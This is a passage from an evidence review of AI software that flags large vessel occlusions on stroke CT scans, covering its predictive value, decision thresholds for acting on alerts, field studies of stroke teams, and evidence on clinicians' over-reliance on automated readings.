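*Automated detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions using Viz.ai software* (Karamchandani, Helms and colleagues, 2022) is the largest single field study. It compared the software's output with neuroradiologists' readings for 3,851 patients through 2021 in a hospital network based in Charlotte, North Carolina. Only 5.7% of the patients had an occlusion in the internal carotid artery or the first segment of the middle cerebral artery (M1), but 61% of the alerts were right. Bayes' rule predicts 34% at that prevalence, using the sensitivity and specificity that Viz.ai reported to the FDA for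 clearance. The software did better because its specificity in Charlotte was 97%, compared with 89.6% in the clearance data. Its sensitivity was 78.2%, lower than in the clearance data.

Detection gets worse further along the artery. M1 divides into the M2 branches, where occlusions can also cause disabling strokes, and specialists increasingly treat them by thrombectomy. When Karamchandani and colleagues also counted occlusions near the start of M2, sensitivity fell to 60.6%, but PPV rose to 77% because 45 of the 109 alerts they had classed as false turned out to be M2 occlusions. Studies that don't count M2 occlusions can therefore class an alert as false even though the patient has an occlusion that may need treatment.

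Other work has found the same weakness:

- In *AI software detection of large vessel occlusion stroke on CT angiography* (2023), a prospective study of 1,822 angiograms, Viz LVO caught every occlusion at the end of the internal carotid artery, 93% of those in M1 and 49% of those in M2.
- Kunst, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Triage*, the study that the FDA added to its letter to hospitals, compared LVO products with their manufacturers' figures and found that sensitivity dropped once they counted arteries beyond the internal carotid and M1.
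- Susanti, Cuandra and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion*, report M2 sensitivities from 13% to 86% across studies and products. The one study they found that tested arteries at the back of the brain had a sensitivity of zero.

These misses barely lower the NPV. In Charlotte it was 99%, even though the software missed 48 of the 220 internal carotid and M1 occlusions. A program that never raised an alert would have had an NPV of 94% there. For a patient with severe symptoms, sensitivity is a better guide to how reassuring the absence of an alert is. In *CATalyze-AI*, 26% of the patients whose angiograms the software rated as low probability went on to have a thrombectomy.

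PPV also varies between patients within a hospital. Delora and colleagues found that both products made more errors in patients whose hearts pumped weakly and in patients with hardened brain arteries. In Charlotte, poor-quality scans and narrowed arteries were among the most common causes of false alerts. A neurologist who knows her patient has heavily calcified arteries has reason to trust the alert less than the hospital's average PPV would suggest.

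### The threshold for acting

Even a PPV of 21% can justify some actions. Pauker and Kassirer introduced a way to work out which ones in 1975, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate it. Let B be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H the net harm of treating one who doesn't. If p is the probability of disease, treatment gains B with probability p and costs H with probability 1 − p. It is worthwhile on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to:

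p > H / (H + B)

The rule also works for decisions other than treatment. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* applies it to referring a patient to a higher level of care, which is similar to deciding whether to transfer a stroke patient. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes the two extremes of the treatment threshold. Clinicians may treat malaria when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

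The original model applies to a doctor who has no further tests available. After a triage alert, a confirming reading is already on its way, so B is only the benefit of acting now instead of waiting for it. A thrombectomy may save a patient's speech, but if the report arrives in ten minutes, only the benefit of starting ten minutes sooner counts towards B. H is the harm of acting early on a false alert, including any harm that can't be undone once the report arrives. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) extended the model to the choice between treating at once and testing first. It sets a separate probability above which a doctor should treat without waiting for the test.

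The values in the next table are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. One unit is the burden of calling in the thrombectomy team unnecessarily, and a ten-minute head start for a patient with an occlusion has a benefit of nine units.

| Action before the confirming reading | H | B | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call in the thrombectomy team | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Send the patient to another hospital | 6 | 9 | 40% |
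| Puncture the artery to start treatment | 171 | 9 | 95% |

On these values, the 33% PPV at the hospital that withdrew its software was easily enough to justify a phone call. The 61% in Charlotte would justify a transfer as well. No field result for LVO software reaches 95%, so the alert alone would not justify starting the procedure at any of these hospitals. Tsuji and colleagues are more cautious. They say that their model, with a PPV of 44%, should not mobilise a team by itself, though they may be thinking of a fuller and more expensive mobilisation than a phone call. A better estimate of PPV would not settle this disagreement, because it is about H and B.

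The threshold should be compared with the individual patient's probability of an occlusion, which depends on the symptoms as well as the alert. Suppose that, before the scan, the woman who cannot speak or move her right arm has a 35% chance of an occlusion, as in the group with high ambulance scores. With the Charlotte accuracy figures, an alert raises this to 93%. For a patient with mild dizziness and an assumed starting chance of 1%, the same alert raises it to only 21%.

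Calling the team for the woman was justified before the alert arrived, because her 35% chance of an occlusion was already above the 10% needed for a call. The alert raised it past the 40% needed for a transfer. If no alert had arrived, her chance would have been 11%, still just enough to keep the team coming while someone read the scan. For the dizzy patient, the alert justifies a call that nobody would otherwise have made, but it doesn't by itself justify a transfer to another city, because his chance of an occlusion is only about half of what a transfer requires.

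If the neurologist can open the images and settle the question in one minute, acting before she looks gains one minute instead of ten. B then falls from 9 to 0.9, and the threshold for calling the team rises from 10% to 53%. An image on a phone often won't settle the question, so the real threshold lies between the two. Still, a clinician who can look at the scan and doesn't will find it hard to justify acting on the alert alone, unless the alert is very likely to be right or acting would do almost no harm if it were wrong. At a small hospital where the report is an hour away and nobody present can read an angiogram, B is much larger, so it makes sense to act on weaker evidence.

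The weak point of this method is the choice of H and B. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that there is no consensus on how to determine a treatment threshold, and that it changes with the patient's condition and the weight clinicians and patients give to each risk. Repeated false alerts can also increase H by taking up radiologists' time and reducing trust. If the harm of calling the team unnecessarily were three units instead of one, the threshold would be 25%, and the call for the dizzy patient would no longer be justified. However, the thresholds for a call and for an arterial puncture are so far apart that no plausible values of H and B would reverse their order.

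Clinicians would also find the rule easier to apply if the software gave a probability instead of a yes or no. *A multicenter validation and calibration of automated software package*, a 2025 study of the Korean product JLK-LVO, grouped the software's scores into four bands, from "unlikely" to "suggestive", that matched how often patients had an occlusion. About 24% of the patients in that study had one, so a hospital with a lower rate would need to recalibrate the bands before comparing them with a threshold.

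Clinicians can use the threshold to tell justified speed from over-reliance. A clinician over-relies on an alert if she takes a step that the current probability doesn't support, or skips a check that was worth the time. In Charlotte 39% of alerts were false, but responding to every one would still have been reasonable. A neurologist who ignored those alerts to avoid unnecessary trips would be relying on them too little.

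## What stroke teams do when an alert arrives

Most field studies of stroke teams compare how long patients waited with and without the software, and many include only patients who went on to have a thrombectomy. This is a reasonable way to test whether correct alerts speed up treatment, but it provides very little evidence about what teams do when an alert is wrong.

### At hospitals that perform thrombectomies

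The best-designed of these studies is the Houston trial by Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues, which tested Viz.ai's triage-only tool in 2021 and 2022. It was a stepped-wedge trial, in which every hospital gets the software but on a different scheduled date. The four centres switched on the alerts six weeks apart, in random order except that the academic centre went last. The staggered dates help separate the software's effect from that of hospitals' ongoing efforts to speed up stroke care.

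The trial included 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, 140 before the alerts were fully in use and 103 afterwards. The median time from arrival to arterial puncture fell from 100 minutes to 88. Adjusted for age, sex and stroke severity, the reduction was 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2).

The share of patients living independently after 90 days was 32% before and 42% after, a difference that could easily be chance. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%. Saving 11 minutes can't plausibly account for such a large drop, and the researchers had no clear explanation. The two groups of patients may have differed in ways the trial didn't measure, which is a reason for some caution about the time saving too.

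Because the trial analysed only patients who had a thrombectomy, it can't show what teams did after false alerts. If the software flagged a narrowed artery as blocked and the neurologist called in the team, that patient would not appear in the results. The trial also excluded patients transferred from other hospitals, where acting on a false alert would have had the worst consequences.

Each hospital also switched on the alerts, phone images and group messaging on the same day. The researchers suggest that the shared platform made it easier for departments to prepare at the same time, and that staff may have worked faster because colleagues could see the case's progress. The 11-minute difference is therefore the combined effect of all three features, and the algorithm's result may account for only a small part of it.

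The University of California, Irvine study also tested a triage-only tool. Its design was weaker, but its group of patients was more useful because it included everyone with suspected stroke who had a usable CT angiogram within a day of symptom onset, whether or not they had an occlusion. The study compared 439 patients scanned between December 2019 and June 2020 with 321 scanned a year later, after the hospital had installed RAPID LVO. The times from arrival to clot-dissolving drugs and to puncture didn't change significantly, probably because the stroke team was often reading the images at the scanner before the alert arrived.

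The published accuracy figures imply that the software raised about 85 alerts over the second period, about 40 of them false. The researchers could have checked how often the stroke team called in the thrombectomy team for those 40 patients, but did not report this. The reported treatment times would be the same whether the neurologists dismissed every false alert or acted on all of them.

One result at UC Irvine could be a sign of deference to the alert, though by trainee radiologists rather than the stroke team. Residents' mean reporting time for scans that showed an occlusion fell from 31 minutes to 7, while more senior radiologists' overall reporting times didn't change significantly. The researchers suggest that less experienced readers may have relied more on the tool. But residents would also report flagged scans sooner if they opened them first and read them as carefully as before.

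After the software arrived at UC Irvine, treated patients left hospital in worse condition than before, by about 4 points on the 42-point NIH stroke scale after adjustment. This is weak evidence of harm because only 43 patients received treatment in the second period, which included the hospital's peak in Covid admissions, and the speed of treatment had not changed.

*The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 84 thrombectomy patients treated before a hospital adopted Viz LVO with 138 treated afterwards, and found a shorter time to puncture after adoption. One of the investigators works for Viz.ai. As in the Houston trial, the data would not include patients who had a false alert and no thrombectomy.

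### When the patient needs a transfer

Software could plausibly save more time when the first hospital can't perform a thrombectomy, because a doctor there has to reach a specialist elsewhere and show them the scan. *VALIDATE* (Devlin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) lists six earlier before-and-after studies of Viz.ai, each at a single centre with 15 to 188 patients. In Memphis, the median time from finishing the angiogram to contacting the neurointerventionalist fell from 26 minutes to 7.

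Pooled results from the Viz.ai studies are similar. In the meta-analysis *Automated Emergent Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Using Viz.ai Software*, transferred patients' time at the first hospital fell by about half a standard deviation. But before-and-after studies can't separate the software's effect from that of other changes at the hospital, and Devlin and colleagues point out that the earlier studies often compared patients treated years apart.

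Devlin and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing different hospitals over the same period, December 2021 to March 2022. They analysed 14,116 emergency stroke consultations at 166 US hospitals, 76 with Viz.ai and 90 without. The same group of remote neurologists saw patients at both kinds of hospital. When they suspected a large vessel occlusion, they contacted a neurointerventionalist, who accepted or declined the patient for thrombectomy. The median time from arrival to that contact was 50 minutes with the software and 89.5 minutes without it.

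The study also contains one of the few results that could reflect false alerts. At hospitals that can't perform thrombectomies, the neurointerventionalist accepted 36% of suspected occlusions with the software and 47% without it. The next table converts the study's counts into rates.

| Per 1,000 stroke consultations at hospitals without thrombectomy | With Viz.ai | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologist suspected an occlusion and contacted the neurointerventionalist | 45 | 38 |
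| Accepted for thrombectomy | 16 | 18 |
| Declined | 29 | 20 |

Neurologists made more calls with the software, and fewer of those calls led to an acceptance. Devlin and colleagues suggest that the app's high-quality images helped neurointerventionalists make better choices and turn down patients who would not have benefited from a transfer. That is plausible, but the same figures could mean that alerts prompted neurologists to call about more patients who had no occlusion. The study doesn't report how many of the declined patients had an occlusion on the confirming reading, which would help distinguish between the two explanations.

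Chance is also a more plausible explanation for the difference in acceptance than the paper suggests. The paper reports a p-value below 0.0001, but a standard test on the published counts gives about 0.02. The hospitals with and without Viz.ai may have differed in other ways too, since each hospital decided for itself whether to buy the software.

*CATalyze-AI* comes closer to showing how doctors use the output. The two Catalan hospitals in the study adopted Methinks Stroke Suite, a triage tool that rates the probability of an occlusion on a plain CT and, if available, on a CT angiogram. The researchers compared 129 patients transferred before the change with 136 transferred after it. If the plain CT rating was high and the patient seemed likely to benefit from thrombectomy, they encouraged the remote neurologists to transfer the patient without waiting for an angiogram, and so to act on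 an alert that nobody could easily check.

The neurologists don't seem to have skipped angiograms very often. The median time from arrival to the transfer request was 59 minutes before the AI alerts were introduced and 61 minutes after. After adjustment, the time fell by 2.4 minutes, which could well be chance. Local hospitals did angiograms on 81% of transferred patients, up from 28%. The researchers think this was probably because angiography had become more widely available, but they also suggest that the neurologists preferred findings they could see for themselves to a prediction alone.

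Decision times also changed little, whether the rating was high or low. Compared with the earlier patients, the adjusted time to the transfer request was about 5 minutes shorter for patients with a high rating on the plain CT and about 1 minute shorter for those with a low rating. Neither difference was statistically significant. If the neurologists had been deferring to the software, they would probably have decided faster after a high rating and more slowly after a low one. But the confidence intervals allow for an effect of several minutes in either direction, so this is only modest evidence against strong deference.

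The study's best-known figures are less useful here. Of the transferred patients with a high rating on the plain CT, 66% had a thrombectomy, compared with 29% of those with a low rating. This gap would exist even if the neurologists had never looked at the software, because patients with a high rating are more likely to have an occlusion and therefore more likely to have a thrombectomy. To measure deference, researchers would need to compare how often patients without an occlusion were transferred after high and low ratings. They would have to include the patients who stayed at the local hospital, many of whom never had a definitive scan of their arteries.

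Doctors may also not look at the output. *CATalyze-AI* cites a large English study, published in 2025, in which hospitals that had a stroke AI tool used it for only 53% of the patients they evaluated. Thrombectomy patients in that study spent 128 minutes at the first hospital when doctors used the software and 192 minutes when they didn't. But doctors may have been more likely to open the software when they already suspected an occlusion, in which case those patients would probably have moved faster anyway.

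### Wasted effort and missed occlusions

None of the Houston, UC Irvine, VALIDATE or *CATalyze-AI* results show how many team activations or transfers false alerts caused. The nearest substitute is the number of futile transfers, which *Optimizing Patient Selection for Interhospital Transfer and Endovascular Therapy* (Stefanou, Stadler and colleagues, 2020) defines as transfers of patients who then don't have a thrombectomy.

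By that definition, the Catalan hospitals wasted fewer transfers after they adopted the software. The share of transferred patients who had no thrombectomy fell from 64% to 52%, and the share who turned out to have no blocked artery fell from 56% to 41%. About 37% of the stroke evaluations in the regional registry led to a transfer in both periods, so the hospitals didn't start transferring people more readily.

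This is mildly reassuring about false alerts, but the extra angiograms probably explain much of the improvement, because they let doctors rule out an occlusion before calling an ambulance. A hospital that adopted the software without doing more angiograms could see the opposite result. Some of these transfers weren't wasted, because the neurologists sometimes sent patients with minor strokes who were at risk of getting worse.

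An unnecessary transfer is rarely dangerous in itself. In *Safety of inter-hospital transfer of patients with acute ischemic stroke*, a 2020 study that didn't involve AI, no patient died or needed resuscitation on the way. Although 11.1% got significantly worse, their strokes probably caused most of the worsening. When an alert is false, the main harms are more likely to be a long ambulance ride, a hospital bed far from home and an ambulance that isn't available to anyone else.

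A missed occlusion can do more damage, because the patient may not get a thrombectomy in time. In *AI-based software to support mechanical thrombectomy transfer decision*, Koszarska, Kotlińska and colleagues ran the software Brainomix 360 on old scans from 95 patients whom five Polish hospitals had referred for thrombectomy. It detected an occlusion in 77. If the hospitals had waited for an alert before transferring anyone, they would have kept the other 18, though some of those patients may not have had a large occlusion.

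Doctors transfer some patients whom the software doesn't flag. Of the 131 transferred patients in *CATalyze-AI* who had a usable result on the plain CT, 69 had a low rating. But the 131 would not include any patient with an occlusion whom a neurologist kept at the local hospital because of a low rating, which would be an omission error.

The Houston trial gives a faint hint of possible errors of this kind. Before the alerts, 14 of the 140 treated patients (10%) had an occlusion in the arteries at the back of the brain, which Viz.ai's software doesn't check. Afterwards, 5 of 103 (5%) did. The share would have fallen if teams had started to treat the absence of an alert as a negative result and missed some of these occlusions. But with so few patients the drop could easily be chance, and the trial found no significant change in where the treated occlusions were. The pattern is worth checking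 in a larger registry.

Adverse event reports to the FDA are unlikely to show how often these errors happen. Someone has to notice that a patient came to harm, trace the harm to the software and file a report. The team usually stands down after a false alert and moves on to the next patient, and the delay after a missed occlusion may look like an ordinary one in a busy emergency department. Even a complete set of reports would not include the total number of alerts, which is needed to calculate a rate. The FDA's 2022 letter warning hospitals about misuse gave no cases or counts.

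Published research may also make the software look better than it is, because hospitals that see no benefit from an alert system have little incentive to write a paper about it. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* (Li, Zhang and Zong, 2026) searched for studies published between 2020 and 2025 and found mostly positive results, with few reports of tools that failed to help.

### Where the saved time comes from

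The more favourable of two interpretations of the time savings is that alerts work by getting an expert to open the images at once. If so, an alert does little more than notify the expert quickly, and when it is false, the expert spends a minute or two looking at a normal artery.

The best support for this comes from a Swedish region that used neither the software's thrombectomy alerts nor its messaging platform. Karlsson, Cadeborn and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system*, followed 970 thrombectomy patients in Västra Götaland, where seven hospitals adopted Brainomix 360 Stroke in June 2022. Neurologists could open the scans and the software's report on their phones, wherever in the region the patient was. The adjusted median time from CT scan to puncture fell from 47 minutes to 35. The improvement came mainly from patients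 first scanned at the smaller hospitals, for whom it fell from 120 minutes to 99.

This suggests that a hospital network can save time without alerts, just by getting the images to the right person. The algorithm's output may still have mattered, because the report included the software's own search for a clot. In that respect, the Swedish hospitals used the software more like a diagnostic aid than a triage alert. A radiologist also reported the findings directly to the neurologist as each part of the scan was done, so the neurologist didn't have to rely on the software alone. As in Houston, faster treatment didn't significantly improve patients' recovery.

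Results from places where experts could already see the images quickly are also consistent with teams not acting on the alerts alone. At UC Irvine, where the team was already at the scanner, adding an algorithm didn't significantly speed up treatment. In Catalonia, where neurologists already had an image-sharing system, it didn't significantly speed up the transfer decision. If teams had been acting on the alerts alone, we would expect at least some gain in both places.

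The less favourable interpretation is that alerts move decisions ahead of the formal reading and nobody has measured the resulting errors. An expert who opens the images at once sees them on a phone, minutes before the radiologist's report, and already knows that the software suspects an occlusion. Alerts would save the same amount of time even if that knowledge sometimes led the expert to see a blockage that wasn't there. The lower acceptance rate in VALIDATE may mean that alerts prompt unnecessary calls, but it also suggests that the neurointerventionalist stops many of them before anyone books an ambulance.

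The favourable interpretation explains the time savings better, at least in networks with a stroke specialist on call, but all the evidence for it comes from such networks. Staff could respond quite differently in a small hospital where an emergency doctor receives the alert and no neurologist is available to open the scan.

Researchers might be able to measure the effect of false alerts without a new trial. The Houston hospitals started sending scans to Viz.ai's server before their alerts went live, and the company withheld the notifications until each hospital's start date. If Viz.ai kept the results, researchers could compare how often the team was called in for patients whose false alerts nobody saw and for later patients whose false alerts reached the team's phones. After allowing for differences in symptoms, any excess in the later group would be a direct estimate of how many unnecessary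 calls the false alerts caused.

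## How emergency doctors and other non-radiologists respond to AI findings

At a small hospital with no neurologist on site, the first person to act on an AI finding may be an emergency doctor who rarely interprets brain scans. Correct output can help her more than it would help a radiologist, because she would miss more on her own, but she is also less able to tell when the output is wrong. The most useful evidence on how such doctors respond comes from studies of diagnostic aids and of software that interprets electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), so it applies only indirectly to triage-only tools.

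### Emergency doctors reading head CT

Novak, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)*, had 30 clinicians from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) read the same 150 head CT scans twice, first on their own and then, after a two-week break, with qER. This diagnostic aid lists the abnormalities it detects and highlights them on the images. Fifteen of the clinicians were emergency doctors, ten were general radiologists and five were radiographers, who operate the scanners. A panel of neuroradiologists found a critical abnormality, such as a bleed, a skull fracture or signs of a stroke, in 98 of the scans.

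With qER, the emergency doctors' sensitivity for critical abnormalities rose from 81% to 88%, similar to the radiologists' sensitivity without it. Across all 30 readers, sensitivity rose by about 7 percentage points, but specificity fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. On average, each reader caught about seven more abnormal scans and misread about three more normal scans as abnormal.

The trade-off looks good in this study, where only a third of the scans were normal. In an emergency department where 10% of scans are abnormal, the same changes would mean that, for every 1,000 scans, doctors catch about 7 more abnormal ones and call about 50 more normal ones abnormal. This might still be worthwhile if the doctor then asks a radiologist to look sooner, but much less so if the doctor transfers the patient.

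The readers did not become significantly better at telling abnormal scans from normal ones, as measured by the area under the curve, which accounts for both missed abnormalities and false alarms. Novak and colleagues conclude that the aid mainly made readers more willing to call a scan abnormal, and that readers dismissed too few of its false marks. They also suggest that emergency doctors using AI might eventually be able to act before the radiologist's report for some groups of patients, if studies in real practice support it.

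To judge whether that would be safe, we would need to know how the doctors did on the scans that qER got wrong. The paper doesn't report those scans separately, but its results for particular findings give some indication. qER wrongly reported an infarct (brain tissue damaged by a lack of blood) on 30% of the scans that didn't show one, and the emergency doctors' specificity for infarcts fell when they used it. This is what we would expect if they accepted some of the false marks. The software also missed 42% of the bleeds within the brain tissue, and the readers as a group got no better at finding those bleeds with its help. We would need a scan-by-scan comparison to tell whether the software's misses led them to miss bleeds they had caught on their own.

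There are other reasons for caution. Everyone read the scans without AI first, so practice may explain part of the improvement in sensitivity. The fall in specificity was only just statistically significant. Qure.ai, which makes qER, supported the study and employs some of the investigators. The emergency doctors had only the short clinical details on the scan request. At the bedside they could also examine the patient, which might help them recognise a false mark.

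### Stroke clinicians reading angiograms

A smaller NHS study, *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography* (Nagaratnam, Mathieson and colleagues, 2025), tested e-CTA, which shows the location of a suspected occlusion and so works more like a diagnostic aid than a triage-only tool. Twenty-one clinicians read 20 angiograms, half of which showed an occlusion. Sixteen of the clinicians specialised in stroke, three in geriatric medicine and two in radiology. None were emergency doctors.

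Each clinician read a random half of the cases with e-CTA and the other half without it. At least two weeks later, they swapped the halves, although nine clinicians completed only the first session. With the software, median accuracy in detecting occlusions rose from 85% to 95%, sensitivity from 82% to 94%, and specificity from 75% to 91%.

Part of this improvement comes from how the researchers scored the answers. Clinicians could reply that they needed a second opinion, and the main analysis counted that reply as an error. They asked for one in 12% of readings without e-CTA and 6% of readings with it. If we count only wrong answers, the error rate fell from about 10% of readings (33 of 338) to about 3% (9 of 322). That is still a clear improvement, but the change in specificity was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded requests for a second opinion.

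A clinician who can't read an angiogram confidently is often right to ask someone else. Skipping the second opinion saves time when the software is right, but may let through a mistake that the other reader would have caught. Nagaratnam and colleagues don't report how often e-CTA was wrong on the 20 cases, so their results can't show whether clinicians stopped asking when they still needed to. If the software made only one or two errors, the study almost entirely tested how clinicians respond to correct output.

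Clinicians also recommended thrombectomy without further imaging more often with the software, in 26% of readings compared with 20% without it. Since half of the patients had an occlusion, many of the extra recommendations may have been right. But the published figures combine patients with and without an occlusion, so they don't show how many patients would have had an unnecessary procedure. Three of the investigators worked for Brainomix, which makes e-CTA, and two others had received consultancy fees from the company.

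### Deliberately wrong advice

Neither NHS study controlled when the software was wrong. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) did, because the researchers wrote the advice themselves with help from human experts. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor received correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two. The researchers told some doctors, chosen at random, that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

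Among the internal medicine and emergency doctors, 42% made a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and 17% rejected the wrong advice both times. Among the radiologists, both figures were 28%. The supposed source of the advice made no significant difference to accuracy in either group.

The non-radiologists' higher failure rate may reflect weaker skills at reading X-rays more than a stronger tendency to defer. Nobody in the experiment read the X-rays without advice, but the internal medicine and emergency doctors would probably have made more mistakes than the radiologists on their own too. Radiologists did about 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors about 38% better, so the quality of the advice mattered about equally to both groups.

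The evidence is better that non-radiologists are less able to recognise bad advice. All the doctors rated the quality of the advice they received, and radiologists lowered their ratings for wrong advice about two and a half times as much as the other doctors did. Wrong advice was especially harmful when the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where doctors often miss disease unless they know to look. Emergency doctors are less likely than radiologists to know about these blind spots.

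Radiologists also rated advice lower when they believed it came from an AI, yet they followed it just as often. What clinicians say about AI may therefore be a poor guide to how they use it. This calls for caution with interviews such as those in *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, in which staff at a tuberculosis screening programme in Manila said they examined an X-ray more thoroughly when they disagreed with the software. They may well have done so, but the interviews can't show how often the second look led to the right answer.

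A later experiment, reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), gave doctors only correct advice. Internal and emergency medicine doctors were about 6% more accurate when the advice came with a mark on the image, which brought them roughly level with the radiologists on the six X-rays analysed. The experiment can't show how incorrect marks would affect their accuracy.

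### What doctors did with wrong ECG readings

ECG machines have printed automatic diagnoses for decades, so researchers can look up what doctors did when the diagnosis was wrong. Much as with a triage alert, the machine produces its reading at once, the doctor who ordered the test may act on it, and a more expert physician may check it later.

*Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004), which Schwartz and colleagues cite, is the classic example. It reviewed 2,298 ECGs from 1,085 patients for whom the computer had reported atrial fibrillation. The computer's reading was wrong for 382 of those patients, and the table shows what happened to them.

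| Outcome | Patients | Share of the 382 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering doctor did not correct the reading | 92 | 24% |
| Unnecessary further tests | 90 | 24% |
| Final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation | 43 | 11% |
| Inappropriate treatment, including rhythm drugs and anticoagulants | 39 | 10% |

Most doctors caught the error, but of the 92 patients whose doctor didn't correct the reading, 42% received treatment they didn't need.

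*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) examined ECGs from 988 patients in southern Sweden in the first half of 2016. The computer had reported atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm disorder, and was wrong for 89 of them (9%). Family doctors had recorded their own interpretation in 77 of those cases and accepted the error in 36 (47%). Twelve patients started anticoagulants unnecessarily, though none had a major bleed while taking them.

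Expertise seems to matter more here than how often the software is wrong. Lindow and colleagues cite a hospital study by Hwan Bae and colleagues in which the software was wrong about as often as the Swedish software (9%), but doctors corrected 85% of the errors. This makes it less likely that the Swedish doctors stopped checking just because their software was usually right, although the two studies used different software in different countries. In nine of the Swedish cases the family doctor asked a cardiologist, and all nine patients ended up with the right diagnosis.

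These records can't show how many of the errors the software caused. In about half of the Swedish errors, extra heartbeats had made the rhythm irregular, and a family doctor might have mistaken that for atrial fibrillation even without the software. The 47% is therefore an upper limit on how often the software misled these doctors, and the true figure is probably lower.

Many clinicians distrust ECG software. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, a 2025 interview study, they called it "wildly inaccurate" and "dangerous", and some recalled being taught to ignore it. Their distrust has some basis. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, also from 2025, found errors in about 39% of the automatic readings for 526 patients. A clinician who always ignores the readings would avoid commission errors but lose the benefit of correct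 readings.

In everyday practice, doctors accept most automated ECG readings. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, a 2025 analysis of 159,630 ECGs, found that physicians changed about 30% of the readings. Those with less than 15 years' experience changed 25%, those with 16 to 23 years changed 42%, and the most experienced changed 28%. The difference between the first two groups fits the idea that less experienced doctors defer more, but the lower rate in the most experienced group doesn't, and a change isn't necessarily a correction.

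The software in the older studies also differs from current AI. Lindow and colleagues think the Swedish program probably looked for a few specific signs, such as an irregular rhythm and the absence of the small waves that normally precede each heartbeat. qER's developers trained it on 300,000 labelled head scans. A doctor who knows that extra beats confuse an ECG program can watch for them, but the errors of an image-reading AI may be harder to anticipate.

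Checking an ECG is also easier than checking an angiogram, because doctors learn to read ECGs in medical school and the tracing is usually right next to the computer's diagnosis. If doctors left a quarter to a half of wrong ECG readings uncorrected, emergency doctors might well accept a larger share of wrong findings on brain scans. But a triage alert only flags a scan for review, while an ECG machine prints a diagnosis. A stroke alert also usually leads to a call to a specialist before anyone treats the patient.

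### Separating the gain from the loss

To measure both effects, a study needs unaided readings of the same cases and separate results for correct and incorrect AI output. Most of the studies above have only one of these.

| Evidence | Readings without software or advice | Separate results for wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Head CT study with emergency doctors | Yes | No |
| Angiogram study with stroke clinicians | Yes | No |
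| Chest X-ray experiment, 2021 | No | Yes |
| Chest X-ray experiment, 2023 | No | No, all advice was correct |
| Hospital and primary care ECG records | No | Yes |
| Two ECG experiments | Yes | Yes |

Novak and colleagues could fill the most important gap in the evidence without recruiting new participants, because their 15 emergency doctors read every scan with and without qER, and the researchers know which scans qER got wrong.

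Until someone does that analysis, the ECG experiments provide the best estimates. In a trial by Tsai and colleagues, summarised by Lindow and colleagues, internal medicine residents read some ECGs with a computer interpretation and others without one. Correct interpretations raised the share of ECGs the residents read correctly from 53% to 68%. Wrong interpretations lowered it from 57% to 48%.

If all errors matter equally, software with those effects helps on balance when it is right more than about 38% of the time. If the same effects applied to triage alerts, which is a big assumption, 100 alerts at the 61% PPV in Charlotte would add about nine correct readings and lose between three and four. At the 21% PPV in the Veterans Affairs service, they would add about three and lose about seven. Even then, the alerts could be worth having, because catching a bleed usually matters more than avoiding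 a false alarm.

The other experiment, reported in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals in the Interpretation*, compared doctors with different expertise. Novotny, Bond and colleagues recruited 30 junior doctors who regularly worked in the emergency department of a hospital in Brno, Czech Republic. Half were training in cardiology and half in other branches of internal medicine. Each doctor read the same 100 ECGs without a suggestion and again with a single suggested diagnosis, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong for half of the ECGs.

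The cardiology trainees did better than the non-cardiologists when neither group had suggestions, but the two groups did equally well when the suggestion was correct, so correct suggestions helped the non-cardiologists more. The non-cardiologists accepted wrong suggestions 42% of the time, compared with 31% for the cardiology trainees, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Both groups did worse with a wrong suggestion than with none, which is direct evidence of over-reliance.

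Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018) report in *Automation bias in medicine* that accuracy dropped by 59% for non-cardiologists and 43% for cardiology trainees when the suggestion was wrong. The paper appears to analyze the same 9,000 readings, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

The evidence that non-specialists gain more from correct output is therefore fairly good. They probably also lose more from wrong output, but this is less certain. Real errors could be harder to reject than the ones in Brno, because real software often fails on tracings that people also find difficult, whereas the Brno researchers chose which suggestions to make wrong. But real software is also wrong much less than half the time, and in practice doctors know something about the patient.

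Doctors may sometimes sense that an AI's advice is wrong. In the 2021 chest X-ray experiment, they often followed wrong advice but felt less confident when they did. Bond and colleagues also found that wrong suggestions reduced doctors' confidence, though confidence then became a less reliable guide to whether they were right. An emergency doctor who doubts an alert therefore has good reason to call a specialist, but confidence alone does not justify skipping the call.

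## Whether the specialist's reading corrects the AI

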